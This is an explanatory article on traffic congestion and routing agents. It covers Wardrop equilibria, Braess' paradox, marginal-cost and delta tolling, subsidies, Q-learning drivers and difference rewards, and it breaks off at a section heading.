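# Rewarding self-interested routing agents for the congestion they cause: external cost in individual rewards

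## Why the fastest route for each driver can be slow for all

Traffic congestion is a delay that road users cause one another. A driver who joins a busy road slightly lengthens the trip of everyone already on it, and a driver who chooses a road only by its travel time ignores that added delay. When all drivers choose this way, their total travel time can be longer than if some of them took another route. Economists have modeled this effect since 1920, and traffic engineers since the 1950s. It now matters for machine learning too, because autonomous vehicles (AVs) may choose their routes with software that learns from experience, and software that learns only to shorten its own vehicle's trip also ignores the delay to others. One remedy, which researchers have tested in simulated cities, is to measure the delay each vehicle causes the others and include it in the reward from which that vehicle's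 software learns.

### Two roads and ten drivers

The oldest version of the problem dates from 1920, when the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou described two roads between the same two points, with carts spread over them so that the trouble of driving was equal on both. He pointed out that moving a few carts off the busier road might greatly ease the trip for those who stayed and hardly slow the other road. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, reprints the passage and explains that Pigou was using the roads to illustrate a general claim about industries with diminishing returns, not studying congestion, as is commonly believed. The claim was wrong, and Pigou dropped the roads from the book's second edition. In 1924 the economist Frank Knight gave the example its lasting form, in which one road is wide but badly surfaced and never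 congested, while the other is good but narrow, so that every truck on it slows all the rest.

In a simple example, ten commuters make the same trip each morning and choose between a direct road, which takes n minutes when n of them use it, and a bypass, which takes 10.5 minutes however many use it. A road's travel-time function gives the travel time in minutes for any number of vehicles on the road. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Jeong and Gastner, 2007) uses nearly the same example, with a bypass of exactly 10 minutes. The extra half minute here breaks a tie, because a driver alone on a 10-minute bypass would take just as long after switching to become the tenth driver on the direct road.

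With all ten drivers on the direct road, each trip takes 10 minutes and the total is 100 minutes. No driver can save time by switching alone, because the bypass takes 10.5 minutes. No other split lasts, since anyone on the bypass can switch to the direct road and arrive in 10 minutes or less. But the total with n drivers on the direct road is n² + 10.5 × (10 − n), which is lowest when n is five. The trips then add up to 25 minutes on the direct road and 52.5 on the bypass, or 77.5 in all.

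| Drivers on the direct road | Minutes each of them takes | External cost of one of them | Total minutes for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 100 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 85 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 78 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 77.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 79 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 88 |

A vehicle's external cost is the extra travel time that its presence causes to all the others. If one of n drivers leaves the direct road, each of the remaining n − 1 saves a minute, so the external cost of a driver there is n − 1 minutes. On the bypass it is zero. The nth driver on the direct road therefore adds 2n − 1 minutes to the total travel time, n of their own and n − 1 of delay to others, while a driver on the bypass adds 10.5. The best split is five and five because the fifth driver on the direct road adds 9 minutes, which is less than 10.5, and the sixth adds 11, which is more. A self-interested driver compares only n with 10.5,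 and with ten drivers n is at most 10, so every driver chooses the direct road.

For a stream of traffic too large to count by car, McDonald writes the same quantity as V × dC/dV, the volume of traffic times the rate at which each trip slows as volume rises. Applied to the ten commuters, this formula would give n instead of the exact n − 1, because it counts drivers among the people they delay. The difference matters less as the number of drivers grows. Several papers on routing call this quantity the marginal cost, but economists usually use that term for the whole 2n − 1, which includes the driver's own travel time.

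The best split leaves some drivers worse off. Compared with the morning when all ten take the direct road, five drivers save 5 minutes each and the five on the bypass lose half a minute each. The split also wouldn't last without some outside pressure, because any driver on the bypass could return to the direct road and arrive in 6 minutes instead of 10.5. That driver would save 4.5 minutes but delay the five already there by a minute each, so the total travel time would rise to 78 minutes.

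### Equilibrium, optimum and the gap between them

The British traffic researcher John Glen Wardrop gave the two outcomes their standard definitions in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952). He wanted to predict how traffic would divide over alternative routes after a road improvement, and proposed two criteria. Under the first, now called the user equilibrium, every route in use takes the same time and no unused route would be quicker. Wardrop thought this outcome was more likely in practice, because traffic should settle where "no driver can reduce his journey time by choosing a new route". Under the second, now called the system optimum, routes are assigned to minimise the average journey time, and therefore the total travel time over all travellers.

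Wardrop also worked out how to recognise the optimum. At the optimum, moving a small amount of traffic from one route in use to another leaves the total travel time unchanged, because otherwise a move in one direction or the other would reduce it. The next vehicle must therefore add the same amount to the total on every route in use. That amount is its own travel time plus its external cost, whereas equilibrium equalises only the travel time. In the one numerical example that Wardrop plotted, with three routes, the advantage of the optimum was "not very great".

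Game theorists treat the same situation as a congestion game, a class that *Fighting for Routes* (2023) credits to Robert Rosenthal. The players share a set of resources, here stretches of road. Each player picks a bundle of resources, here a route, and incurs the sum of their costs. The cost of a resource depends on how many players use it, not on which players use it.

A quantity called the potential explains why traffic in these games settles. Each road contributes the time it would take with one driver, plus the time with two, and so on up to the number actually there, and the potential is the sum over all roads. For the ten commuters, with n on the direct road, it is (1 + 2 + … + n) + 10.5 × (10 − n). When one driver changes route, the potential changes by exactly as much as that driver's own travel time. If drivers move one at a time and only when they gain, every move lowers the potential,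 and since there are only so many ways to arrange the drivers, the moves must eventually end at an equilibrium. But moves that lower the potential can raise the total travel time. If all ten drivers start on the bypass and cross to the direct road one by one, the total falls from 105 minutes to 77.5 as the first five cross and climbs back to 100 as the other five follow, while the potential falls the whole way, from 105 to 55.

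The usual measure of the damage is the price of anarchy, the total travel time at equilibrium divided by the total at the optimum. If a game has several equilibria, the worst one counts. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) traces the term to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999). For the ten commuters, the ratio is 100/77.5, or about 1.29. It cannot exceed 4/3 if travel times rise in a straight line with traffic and each driver is a negligible share of the whole. A textbook version of Pigou's roads reaches this limit. One road always takes 1 unit of time, and the other takes a time equal to the fraction of drivers who use it, so the total is 1 at equilibrium and 3/4 at the optimum.

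Steeper functions allow worse ratios, and Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025) note in *Transportation Network Analysis* that for some families of functions the ratio has no upper limit. If the travel time on the second of those two roads were the tenth power of the fraction of drivers taking it, the ratio would be about 3.5. Engineers commonly use a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads in which delay grows with a power of the ratio of traffic to capacity, and Youn and colleagues also set that power at ten, based on traffic measurements. With their values, travel takes 20% longer on a road filled to capacity than on an empty one, and more than twice as long on a road 20% over capacity.

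Youn and colleagues applied the formula to maps of three cities. In a model of Boston and Cambridge with 246 road segments and 88 intersections, they sent a single stream of traffic from Harvard Square to Boston Common and compared the equilibrium with the optimum at different traffic volumes. The ratio peaked at about 1.30, at 10,000 vehicles an hour. Similar runs peaked at 1.24 in London and 1.28 in New York. Each run used only one pair of endpoints. On a nearly empty network the ratio is close to 1, because drivers barely slow each other down. In artificial networks where travel times rose linearly with traffic, the ratio also returned to 1 under very heavy traffic, where selfish and optimal drivers divide over the roads in the same proportions.

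Measurements on actual trips are harder to interpret. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* compared the recorded journeys of Singapore students with the best durations that Google's directions service gave for the same trips. For students who went to school by private transport, the ratio of recorded to best duration was 1.40 using Google's heavy-traffic durations and 1.94 using its light-traffic ones. Detours and stops would also raise this ratio, so it is weak evidence about the effect of self-interest.

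### A new road that slows everyone

In the ten-driver example, selfish route choices still save some drivers half a minute. Braess' paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968, is a harsher case in which adding a road to a network slows every traveller. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2002) explains the paradox with highways, although its main interest is data networks, where the program at each junction normally sends its packets down whichever path is best for those packets.

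Two highways join the same two towns. Each has a narrow stretch, where the travel time is 10x when x travellers use it, and a wide stretch, where it is 50 + x. The narrow stretch comes first on the northern highway and last on the southern one. Six travellers split evenly between the highways, so each trip takes 30 + 53 = 83.

Now somebody builds a short link, with a cost of 10 + x, from the end of the northern narrow stretch to the start of the southern one. A lone traveller would benefit, since the route through both narrow stretches and the link costs 31, while either highway route costs 61. With six travellers, the following happens.

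1. One traveller leaves the northern highway for the link. The new trip costs 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, a saving of 2. The southern narrow stretch now carries four travellers instead of three, so the three on the southern highway pay 93 each. The two still on the northern highway pay 82, since their wide stretch is a little emptier.
2. One of the three southern travellers, now paying 93, tries the link as well. That trip costs 40 + 12 + 40 = 92, a saving of 1.
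3. Two travellers are now on each of the three paths, and all six pay 92. Anyone who changed path again would pay at least 93, so there they stay.

Two travellers made sensible choices that saved them 2 units and 1 unit at the time, but everyone ended up 9 units worse off than before the link existed. The link itself is quick even with two travellers on it, but it lets one person use both narrow stretches on a single trip, so each stretch carries four travellers instead of three. The first move had an external cost of 28 units, because the traveller who gained 2 units added 10 to the trips of each of three others and saved two others 1 each. The best use of the enlarged network is to leave the link empty, for a total of 498 units against 552 at equilibrium. All six travellers would then be better off, but each would still have a reason to use the link.

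The paradox also occurs in models of real road networks. When Youn and colleagues closed the streets of their Boston model one at a time, most closures slowed travel at equilibrium, but six made it faster. They found seven such streets in London and twelve in New York. Which streets have this effect depends on where trips start and end, so these results alone don't justify closing a street.

### Drivers that learn

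The argument so far holds however drivers learn which route is quickest. Human commuters rely mostly on habit and experience. An AV may use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program, the agent, tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that have brought higher rewards. In route choice, the action is a route. The simplest reward is minus the travel time, so a 10-minute trip gets −10 and a quicker trip gets a higher reward. An agent with only this reward is selfish in the narrow sense that its reward doesn't include anyone else's travel time.

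Shou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Markov Routing Games*, explain one common learning rule, Q-learning, for road traffic. When the agent makes a single choice per trip, the rule comes down to keeping one estimate for each route and nudging it after each trip:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (reward − old estimate)

The learning rate η, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each trip moves the estimate. If an agent's estimate for the direct road is −8, today's trip takes 10 minutes and η is 0.2, the estimate drops to −8.4. Most days the agent takes the route with the best estimate. Occasionally it has to take another one, because otherwise it might never again try a route that was slow once by chance. Researchers call these trials exploration.

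Commuting suits this kind of learning because the same trip recurs day after day. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) presents open-source software that connects learning agents to SUMO, a simulator that models each vehicle's movement through a street network. In each episode, which represents one day, every agent chooses a route, follows it to its destination and receives a reward. It can choose a different route only the next day. Shou and colleagues instead let their agents choose again at every junction.

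The problem becomes more complicated when many agents learn at once, which is the subject of multi-agent reinforcement learning. Suppose all ten commuters are learning agents, and that early on each takes the bypass one day in ten, to explore. For an agent on the direct road, the trip then takes 9.1 minutes on average, one minute due to its own presence and 8.1 due to the others. Later the other nine stop exploring, and the same trip takes 10 minutes. The agent's reward for taking the direct road has fallen, although neither the road nor the agent's behaviour has changed. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) calls such an environment non-stationary and also calls the difficulty the moving target problem. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that the effect is stronger the less the agents know about one another's policies, the rules by which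 they choose. Commuters who see only their own travel times know almost nothing about the other commuters' policies.

The proofs that Q-learning finds the best action assume that the same action in the same situation always has the same odds of each reward, which isn't true when other agents are also learning. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents that learn as though they were alone may never settle, except in a few special cases, though they often do well enough in practice. Shou and colleagues raise this as an objection to earlier work on route choice. Their own agents also take into account how much traffic is on the road they have just entered, and they settled on a version of the user equilibrium in which traffic varies over time.

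Better learning does not remove the inefficiency, because selfish agents that learn well arrive at the user equilibrium, however inefficient it is. *Fighting for Routes* reports a related result for route planners trained by reinforcement learning, where each planner controls a share of the vehicles and acts only in that share's interest. These planners were prone to the same inefficient routing that the theory predicts.

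The reason is that each agent's reward counts only its own travel time. If all ten commuters have settled on the direct road and one tries the bypass one morning, its reward is −10.5 instead of −10, so it lowers its estimate of the bypass and goes back. The other nine each arrive a minute sooner, but the explorer's reward does not include those nine minutes. A road toll would account for them as a charge on the direct road, and a difference reward would do so by comparing the day with one on which the agent had not driven. The other nine agents' rewards do rise, but each agent credits the gain to the direct road and raises its estimate of that road.

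## Charging learning drivers a toll for the delay they cause

A toll on the direct road gives a selfish commuter a reason to leave it, because a driver who takes the bypass stops paying. Economists recommend the marginal-cost toll. If a road takes c(n) minutes with n users, each of them pays n × c′(n), where c′(n) is the rate at which the trip slows as traffic grows. This is McDonald's formula for external cost in other letters. If drivers treat the toll as so many extra minutes of travel, each of them tries to minimise

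c(n) + n × c′(n)

### Why tolled drivers reach the optimum

Drivers on a road spend a total of n × c(n) minutes on it, and the derivative of this total is c(n) + n × c′(n). A tolled driver's cost therefore equals the travel time that one more vehicle adds to the total. At equilibrium this amount is the same on every route in use, which is Wardrop's condition for the system optimum. The argument also requires each extra vehicle to slow the road at least as much as the one before, since otherwise traffic could meet the condition without minimising total travel time. Martin Beckmann, Charles McGuire and Christopher Winsten proved the result in 1956.

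In the ten-commuter example, the direct road has c(n) = n and c′(n) = 1, so the toll n·c′(n) is n and each driver's cost with the toll is 2n. With five drivers on the road, that cost is 10, which is less than the bypass's 10.5. A sixth driver would face 12, so only five take the direct road. This split minimizes the total delay. A toll equal to the exact external cost, n − 1, produces the same split, because the cost is 9 with five drivers and 11 with six.

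The two tolls can produce different splits, because the derivative also charges drivers for delaying themselves. If the bypass took 11.5 minutes, the best split would put six drivers on the direct road, for a total of 82 minutes. The exact toll produces that split, since the sixth driver's travel time plus toll is 11. The derivative makes it 12, so the sixth driver stays on the bypass and the total is 82.5. The exact toll also changes the potential, the quantity that falls whenever a driver makes a switch that lowers their own time plus toll. For the ten commuters with the 10.5-minute bypass, the potential becomes n² + 10.5 × (10 − n), which is the total travel time. Any switch that lowers a driver's time plus toll therefore shortens the total as well.

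Marginal-cost tolls also remove Braess' paradox from the six-traveller network. The first traveller to try the new link still saves 2 units of time, but with tolls the trip costs 152, compared with 116 on the highway, so the link stays empty.

### Setting the toll from the delay on the road

An exact marginal-cost toll needs a separate price for each stretch of road, adjusted as traffic changes. *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (2026) describes this as largely infeasible in practice and notes that most working schemes use simpler, often fixed charges, such as the toll on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge.

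A fixed toll can't be right for all traffic. *Real-time Adaptive Tolling Scheme for Optimized Social Welfare in Traffic Networks* (Sharon, Hanna and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two destinations, each of which drivers can reach by a shortcut or a highway. The travel time on the shortcut equals the fraction of all traffic using it, while the highway takes 1 unit to the first destination and half a unit to the second. The right toll on the shortcut is 0.5 when more than half the drivers are going to the first destination and 0.25 when fewer than a quarter are.

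Their own scheme, delta-tolling, calculates each toll from the current delay. It relies on the Bureau of Public Roads formula, which has the form c(n) = T + a × nᵏ, where T is the travel time on the empty road and a and k are constants. The marginal-cost toll is then

n × c′(n) = k × a × nᵏ = k × (c(n) − T)

The toll is k times the delay, so nobody has to count vehicles or know the road's capacity. With the usual k of 4, a driver who takes 15 minutes on a road that takes 10 when empty is delayed by 5 minutes and pays a toll equivalent to 20 minutes.

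Drivers who respond to current tolls can all respond at once. If the shortcut is empty and free, everyone plans to use it. It then jams, its toll jumps, everyone plans to avoid it, and it empties again. Sharon and colleagues therefore smooth the toll:

new toll = R × k × (current travel time − T) + (1 − R) × old toll

With R at 1, the toll follows every fluctuation in traffic, including the stop at each red light, but as R approaches 0, it hardly responds to traffic. The best value in the tests was about 0.0001.

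Delta-tolling was tested in two main simulators, on the road networks of Sioux Falls, a standard test case, and downtown Austin. The simpler simulator finds the equilibrium directly from the travel-time formula. Delta-tolling reached the system optimum there, but the optimum was not much better than the equilibrium. Average trips fell from 20.74 to 19.95 minutes in Sioux Falls and from 21.92 to 21.78 in Austin. The second simulator moves traffic along the roads like a fluid, so full roads block the roads behind them, and drivers reconsider their route at every intersection. In this simulator, average trips fell from 24.74 to 19.92 minutes in Sioux Falls and, at the best multiplier tested, from 20.67 to 15.64 in Austin.

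Sharon and colleagues describe these last results as reductions of 24% and 32%, but those figures express the time saved as a share of the shorter, tolled trip. Relative to the untolled trip, their averages show reductions of about 19% and 24%. They also report that social welfare rose by 26% in Sioux Falls and 33% in Austin. That measure values each driver's time at a different rate, drawn from the distribution of US incomes, and assumes that the authority returns all the toll money. The gains are much larger in the second simulator because it models jams, while the simpler one lets traffic exceed a road's capacity without forming a queue.

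### Tolls that are too low or too high

An authority that misjudges k, or the money value of a minute, will set every toll wrong by the same factor. Sharon, Boyles and colleagues (2019), in *Marginal Cost Pricing with a Fixed Error Factor in Traffic Networks*, proved that tolls that are too low in this way never make the total travel time worse than having no toll, and that raising them towards the correct level never makes it worse either. If each toll is r times the marginal-cost toll, traffic settles where it minimises

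r × total travel time + (1 − r) × potential

Setting r to 0 gives the ordinary user equilibrium, and setting it to 1 gives the system optimum. Between 0 and 1, raising r puts more weight on total travel time, so the total can only fall or stay the same. Above 1, the total can only rise or stay the same, and it has no general upper limit. Suppose one road takes a time equal to the fraction of drivers on it and another always takes 100. Total travel time is lowest when everyone takes the first road, but a large enough r would push nearly everyone onto the second, which has no toll because extra traffic doesn't slow it.

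In simulations of six networks, from Sioux Falls to the Chicago region, setting the toll moderately too high or too low did little harm. Charging half the correct toll achieved roughly 90% or more of the possible saving on every network, and charging double achieved at least 85%. The possible saving was only 2% to 5% of total travel time. Very high tolls approach the case where drivers consider only the toll and ignore their own travel time. In that case, total travel time on the Eastern Massachusetts network was 15% higher than with no toll.

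The guarantee covers only errors that are the same everywhere. If two identical roads share traffic equally, an error in the toll on one shifts drivers between them and increases total travel time. The proof also assumes steady traffic and drivers who all value time equally. In a simulator with moving queues and differing values of time, Sharon and colleagues still found that performance improved up to some toll level and then declined.

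### Drivers that learn from the toll

The proof that tolls lead to the optimum assumes that drivers find the equilibrium. Ramos, da Silva and colleagues tried to fill this gap with toll-based Q-learning, first in *Learning System-Efficient Equilibria in Route Choice Using Tolls* (2018) and then, with more networks, in *Toll-based reinforcement learning for efficient equilibria in route choice* (2020). Each simulated driver is a Q-learner that repeats the following steps each day.

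1. It picks a route, at random when it explores.
2. At the end of the trip it observes its own travel time f. It already knows F, the time the same route takes when empty.
3. It works out its toll as k × (f − F), the delta-tolling formula applied to the whole route.
4. Its reward is −[f + k × (f − F)], which it uses to update its estimate for the route.
5. It multiplies both its learning rate and its exploration probability by a constant slightly below 1, so both shrink towards zero.

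The driver doesn't need to know anyone else's route, because it can tell from its own delay how crowded the road was. For the ten commuters, k is 1 and the direct road takes no time when empty. If all ten take it, each gets a reward of −20, compared with −10.5 on the bypass, so some will soon switch.

The driver learns its toll only after the trip. Ramos and colleagues consider this fairer than posting a toll based on earlier traffic. They imagine six drivers on the direct road on the first day, ten on the second and five on the third. Tolls calculated after each trip would be 6, 10 and 5. Tolls based on the previous day's traffic would be 0, 6 and 10, so drivers would pay the most on the third day, when they had found the best split.

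The convergence theorem states that these drivers approach the user equilibrium of the tolled network, and therefore the system optimum. It assumes that travel times follow a formula like the one above, that everyone weighs time and money equally, and that a road's travel time depends only on how many drivers use it that day, whatever the hour. One step of the proof is weak because it requires each driver to keep trying every route forever, which isn't possible when the exploration probability shrinks by a constant factor. At the factor of 0.999 that Ramos and colleagues used on most networks, a driver would make only about 1,000 random choices in all, however long the simulation ran, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

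Ramos and colleagues tested the toll on fifteen networks, with between 1,700 and 360,600 drivers, over 10,000 simulated days. They report that average travel time came within 0.2% of the optimum and that trips were 9.1% faster than with ordinary Q-learning. But eleven of the networks were enlarged versions of Braess' network, on one of which ordinary Q-learners took a third longer than the optimum. On the three networks modelled on real places, the toll shortened trips by only about 0.7% in Anaheim, 0.8% in Sioux Falls and 2.2% in Eastern Massachusetts, because ordinary learners were already close to the optimum there. The 10,000 days also amount to more than 27 years of commuting, so a vehicle would have to do most of this learning in simulation.

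### Drivers who value time and money differently

A toll worth ten minutes to one driver may be worth two to another. Ramos, Rădulescu and colleagues (2020), in *Toll-Based Learning for Minimising Congestion under Heterogeneous Preferences*, give each driver a weight w between 0 and 1 for money and 1 − w for time, so that a trip costs (1 − w) × time + w × toll. With a uniform toll, drivers with a low w mostly ignore it and drivers with a high w overreact. Their remedy is to ask each driver for w and charge a personal toll of

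(marginal-cost toll + w × travel time) / w

Substituting this into the driver's cost gives travel time plus the marginal-cost toll, whatever w is. On the direct road with five drivers, the travel time and the marginal-cost toll are both 5, so a driver with a w of 0.25 would pay 25 and one with a w of 0.8 would pay 11.25. Both would regard the trip as costing 10. The scheme collects far more money than ordinary marginal-cost tolls. Even drivers on the bypass, who delay nobody, would pay 10.5 each.

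To limit this, the authority returns a share of the money, split equally among all drivers who travel between the same two points. The refund doesn't depend on the route, so it should not affect which route they choose. When w varied evenly between 0 and 1, the average travel time was 0.2% above the optimum, compared with 2% for both delta-tolling and the earlier toll-based Q-learning. With half the money returned, it was 0.4% above the optimum.

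Drivers have a reason to lie about w, because reporting a higher w lowers their toll. Every 100 days, the scheme compares each driver's routes with the reported w and fines those whose routes match it too rarely. In the simulations, the fines removed the small loss that misreporting had caused. But a driver could still avoid the fine and pay a lower toll by reporting a high w and taking exactly the routes that a driver with that w would take. This would not worsen traffic, but it would make the tolls unfair. *Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences* avoids this problem by adjusting tolls using only the number of vehicles observed on each road, so drivers don't have to report anything.

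### Tracing delay through a queue

A formula based on the number of vehicles charges everyone on a road the same toll, but in a queue the external cost depends on a car's position, and the last car delays no one. *Optimal Road Pricing* (Kaddoura and Kickhöfer, 2014) calculates individual charges in MATSim, a simulator in which travellers revise their daily plans over many repetitions of the same day. Each simulated road has a minimum travel time and a maximum rate at which vehicles can leave it. When a car leaves a road late, the program goes back through the cars that left just before it and assigns each a share of the delay.

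In one example, three cars enter a road one second apart. The road takes ten seconds to drive, and only one car can leave every three seconds. The first car leaves on time. The second waits 2 seconds, which the program charges to the first. The third waits 4 seconds, of which the program charges 3 to the second car and 1 to the first. The program therefore charges the first two cars for 3 seconds each and the third for none. If a queue blocks the road behind it, a delayed car carries the unassigned delay forward until it reaches the bottleneck, where the program charges it to the cars ahead.

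These charges add up to the total delay, but they don't always equal external cost. Without the first car, the second would not have waited and the third would have waited 2 seconds instead of 4. The first car's external cost is therefore 4 seconds, but it pays for 3. Kaddoura and Nagel (2018), in *Congestion pricing in a real-world oriented agent-based simulation context*, acknowledge that the method may set tolls too low. They tried a version in which every car ahead pays a full interval for every delayed car behind it, which would charge the first car in this example for 6 seconds.

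Their other concern is that the calculation holds everyone else's choices fixed. Suppose an eleventh commuter joins the ten on the direct road, which lengthens the trip to 11 minutes and delays the other ten by a minute each. The bypass takes 10.5 minutes, so one of the ten will switch to it, and the other nine will take 10 minutes again. The newcomer then delays the others by a total of half a minute instead of ten minutes. MATSim partly accounts for such reactions by recalculating charges after travellers have revised their plans.

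*Marginal Congestion Cost Pricing in a Multi-agent Simulation* (Kaddoura, 2015) applied the method to the large road network of Greater Berlin and found great potential to reduce congestion. But Kaddoura and Nagel found that a much simpler rule gave higher welfare in the same region. Under that rule, everyone who uses a road in the same time interval pays the same price, and the program adjusts the price between repetitions according to how congested the road was. Kaddoura and Nagel suggest that the simpler rule works better while travellers are still learning. Tolls based on a more exact account of who delayed whom may therefore be worse for travellers to learn from.

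### Paying drivers to take the slower route

An authority can also pay drivers to leave the busy road. If it offered each of the ten commuters money worth 5 minutes to take the bypass, the bypass would seem to take 5.5 minutes and the traffic would split five and five. The authority would pay out 25 minutes' worth of money, the same amount that a toll worth 5 minutes on the direct road would raise.

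*Dynamic Incentives for Efficient Traffic Management* (Pardo-González, Vosough and colleagues, 2025) studied what a limited subsidy budget could achieve. It simulated 1,100 trips in the Kamppi district of Helsinki in the traffic simulator SUMO. Each trip had a learning agent that chose which route, if any, to subsidise. The payment just covered the driver's extra travel time over the fastest route, and the simulated driver always accepted it. The agents learned from a mix of their own driver's travel time and the total travel time across the network.

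| Budget for payments | Total travel time, hours | Compared with SUMO's equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 170.0 | −23% |
| 50,000 seconds | 198.1 | −10% |
| 10,000 seconds | 220.6 | about the same |
| None | 258.0 | +17% |

SUMO's own equilibrium calculation gave a travel time of 219.8 hours without payments, so the budget of 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours, equals 6.3% of that time. The comparison depends on this baseline. With no budget, the method of Pardo-González and colleagues sent every driver down the route that looked shortest and did much worse than SUMO. Even the smallest budget saved 15% compared with that result. The simulation also does not model drivers refusing payment. Refusals would matter a good deal in practice, since a payment that only just covers the lost time gives a driver little reason to accept.

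### A toll is not a reward term

With the marginal-cost toll, five of the ten commuters take the direct road, where they spend 5 minutes and pay a toll worth another 5. They are no better off than when all ten used that road and the trip took 10 minutes, and the five on the bypass are half a minute worse off. But the toll raises money worth 25 minutes. If the authority shares it equally, each commuter gets back the equivalent of 2.5 minutes. Counting time, toll and refund, the trip then amounts to 7.5 minutes on the direct road and 8 on the bypass, so everyone is better off than before the toll.

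A designer can instead include the same number in the reward of an AV's learning software, so that nobody pays it. This needs no exchange rate between minutes and money, because both parts of the reward can be in minutes. It also raises no revenue, so the owners of the five vehicles on the bypass receive nothing for arriving after 10.5 minutes. Unlike a toll, which raises the price of a selfish choice, a reward term changes the software's objective, and an owner who wanted the faster trip would have a reason to remove it. Ramos and colleagues prefer tolls partly because an authority can impose a toll but can't require drivers to be altruistic.

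The learning rule works the same way whether or not anyone collects the toll. A designer who only needs a number for the reward can also measure external cost without a formula for each road, for instance by comparing the day's traffic with what it would have been without the vehicle.

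## Rewarding an agent by comparison with a world without it

When all ten commuters take the direct road, their trips add up to 100 minutes. If one of them stayed at home, the other nine would take 9 minutes each, or 81 in all, so that commuter's trip adds 19 minutes to the total. This calculation needs only the two totals, and no formula for the road. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, built a general reward for learning agents on the same comparison. Wolpert and Tumer call it the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Most later papers call it the difference reward:

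D = G(z) − G(z without i)

Here z records what every agent did, "z without i" is the same record with agent i removed, and G is the system's score, where higher is better. If G is minus the total travel time, the commuter's difference reward is −100 − (−81) = −19. A designer can give the agent a default action in the comparison instead of removing it. With the bypass as the default, total travel time on the comparison day is 91.5 minutes, so the difference reward is −8.5.

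### Own travel time plus external cost

The total travel time on any day is agent i's own travel time plus everyone else's. On the same day without agent i, only everyone else's remains. Subtracting one total from the other gives

total with i − total without i = own travel time + (others' time with i − others' time without i)

The expression in brackets is the external cost of agent i, so

own travel time + external cost = total with i − total without i

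The right-hand side is the negative of the difference reward. So a designer who subtracts the external cost, multiplied by a social weight β of 1, from the selfish reward gets the difference reward. For a commuter on the direct road with n drivers, the left-hand side is n + (n − 1) and the right-hand side is n² − (n − 1)², and both equal 2n − 1. On the bypass, both sides are 10.5.

The identity doesn't depend on how congestion works. It holds with queues, with traffic lights and when a vehicle speeds up some of the others, as long as both totals cover the same other vehicles, with the same routes and departure times, and all of them arrive.

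### Alignment and learnability

In *Aligning social welfare and agent preferences to alleviate traffic congestion* (2008), Tumer, Welch and Agogino set two requirements for an agent's reward. First, it should be aligned with the system's score, G, so that when one agent alone changes its action, its reward rises if and only if G rises. Wolpert and Tumer call such a reward "factored". Second, the reward should respond clearly to the agent's own action and little to the actions of others, a property they call learnability.

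To prove that the difference reward is aligned, suppose agent i switches from one action to another while everyone else does the same as before. G(z without i) describes a day on which the agent did not act, so it does not change, and D changes by exactly as much as G(z). The same argument works if the designer replaces the agent's action with a default instead of removing the agent. When a commuter leaves the crowded direct road for the bypass, the commuter's reward goes from −19 to −10.5 if the designer removes the agent, and from −8.5 to 0 if the default is the bypass. The gain is 8.5 either way. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, call two games strategically equivalent if their payoffs differ only by terms like G(z without i), which a player's own action cannot affect.

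The proof fails if the comparison day still includes effects of the agent's action. A router's choice of link changes the traffic at routers further on, and deleting only that choice would leave the changed traffic in the record. Wolpert and Tumer therefore define an agent's effect set as everything its action influences, and remove the whole set. They then compute G on the altered record without working out how the remaining agents would have reacted, so the record need not describe a day that could have happened. If the agents are commuters who all fix their routes before leaving home, the designer has to remove only the agent's own trip.

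Rewards can add up to the system's score without being aligned with it. Selfish rewards add up to the score, since ten rewards of −10 make −100, but they lead the commuters away from the best split. A sixth driver on the direct road gains less than the other five lose, but that driver's reward includes only the gain. Wolpert and Tumer point out that agents with such rewards can even bring the system to its lowest possible score. Difference rewards are aligned, but at the best split they sum to −97.5, while the system's score is −77.5. The gap of 20 is the sum of the external costs of the five drivers on the direct road.

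A simpler way to get alignment is to give every agent the system's score as its reward, an arrangement known as a team game. But each agent's reward then also depends on what everyone else did. The table shows the rewards of one commuter who considers leaving the direct road while the other nine stay on it. The last column shows how much the reward for taking the bypass can vary from day to day when the other nine also change routes.

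| Reward | On the direct road | On the bypass | Gain from switching | Possible rewards for the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish reward | −10 | −10.5 | −0.5 | always −10.5 |
| System's score | −100 | −91.5 | +8.5 | −105 to −77.5 |
| Difference reward | −19 | −10.5 | +8.5 | always −10.5 |

A commuter rewarded with the system's score might take the bypass on two days, one when the other drivers spread out well and one when they don't, and get rewards 27.5 minutes apart for the same action. The difference reward for the direct road still varies, from −1 to −19, but only with the number of drivers on that road, which is what the agent has to learn about.

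The problem grows with the size of the system. A city might have 100 copies of the two roads and 1,000 commuters. If the total on each pair of roads varies independently by about 2 minutes from day to day, the city's total varies by about 20 minutes. At the best split, a commuter who moves from the direct road to the bypass adds 1.5 minutes to the city's total, which is hard to detect among changes of 20 minutes. The difference reward is the same as in the smaller example, because the other 99 pairs contribute equally to both terms and cancel.

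The subtraction doesn't always help this much. Tumer and colleagues note that if an agent affects everything in the system, there is nothing left to subtract, and the difference reward is just the system's score. Wolpert and Tumer sometimes deliberately leave weak or distant effects out of the effect set. The reward is then less noisy but no longer exactly aligned, a trade-off they expect to be worthwhile.

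### The optimum becomes an equilibrium, but perhaps not the only one

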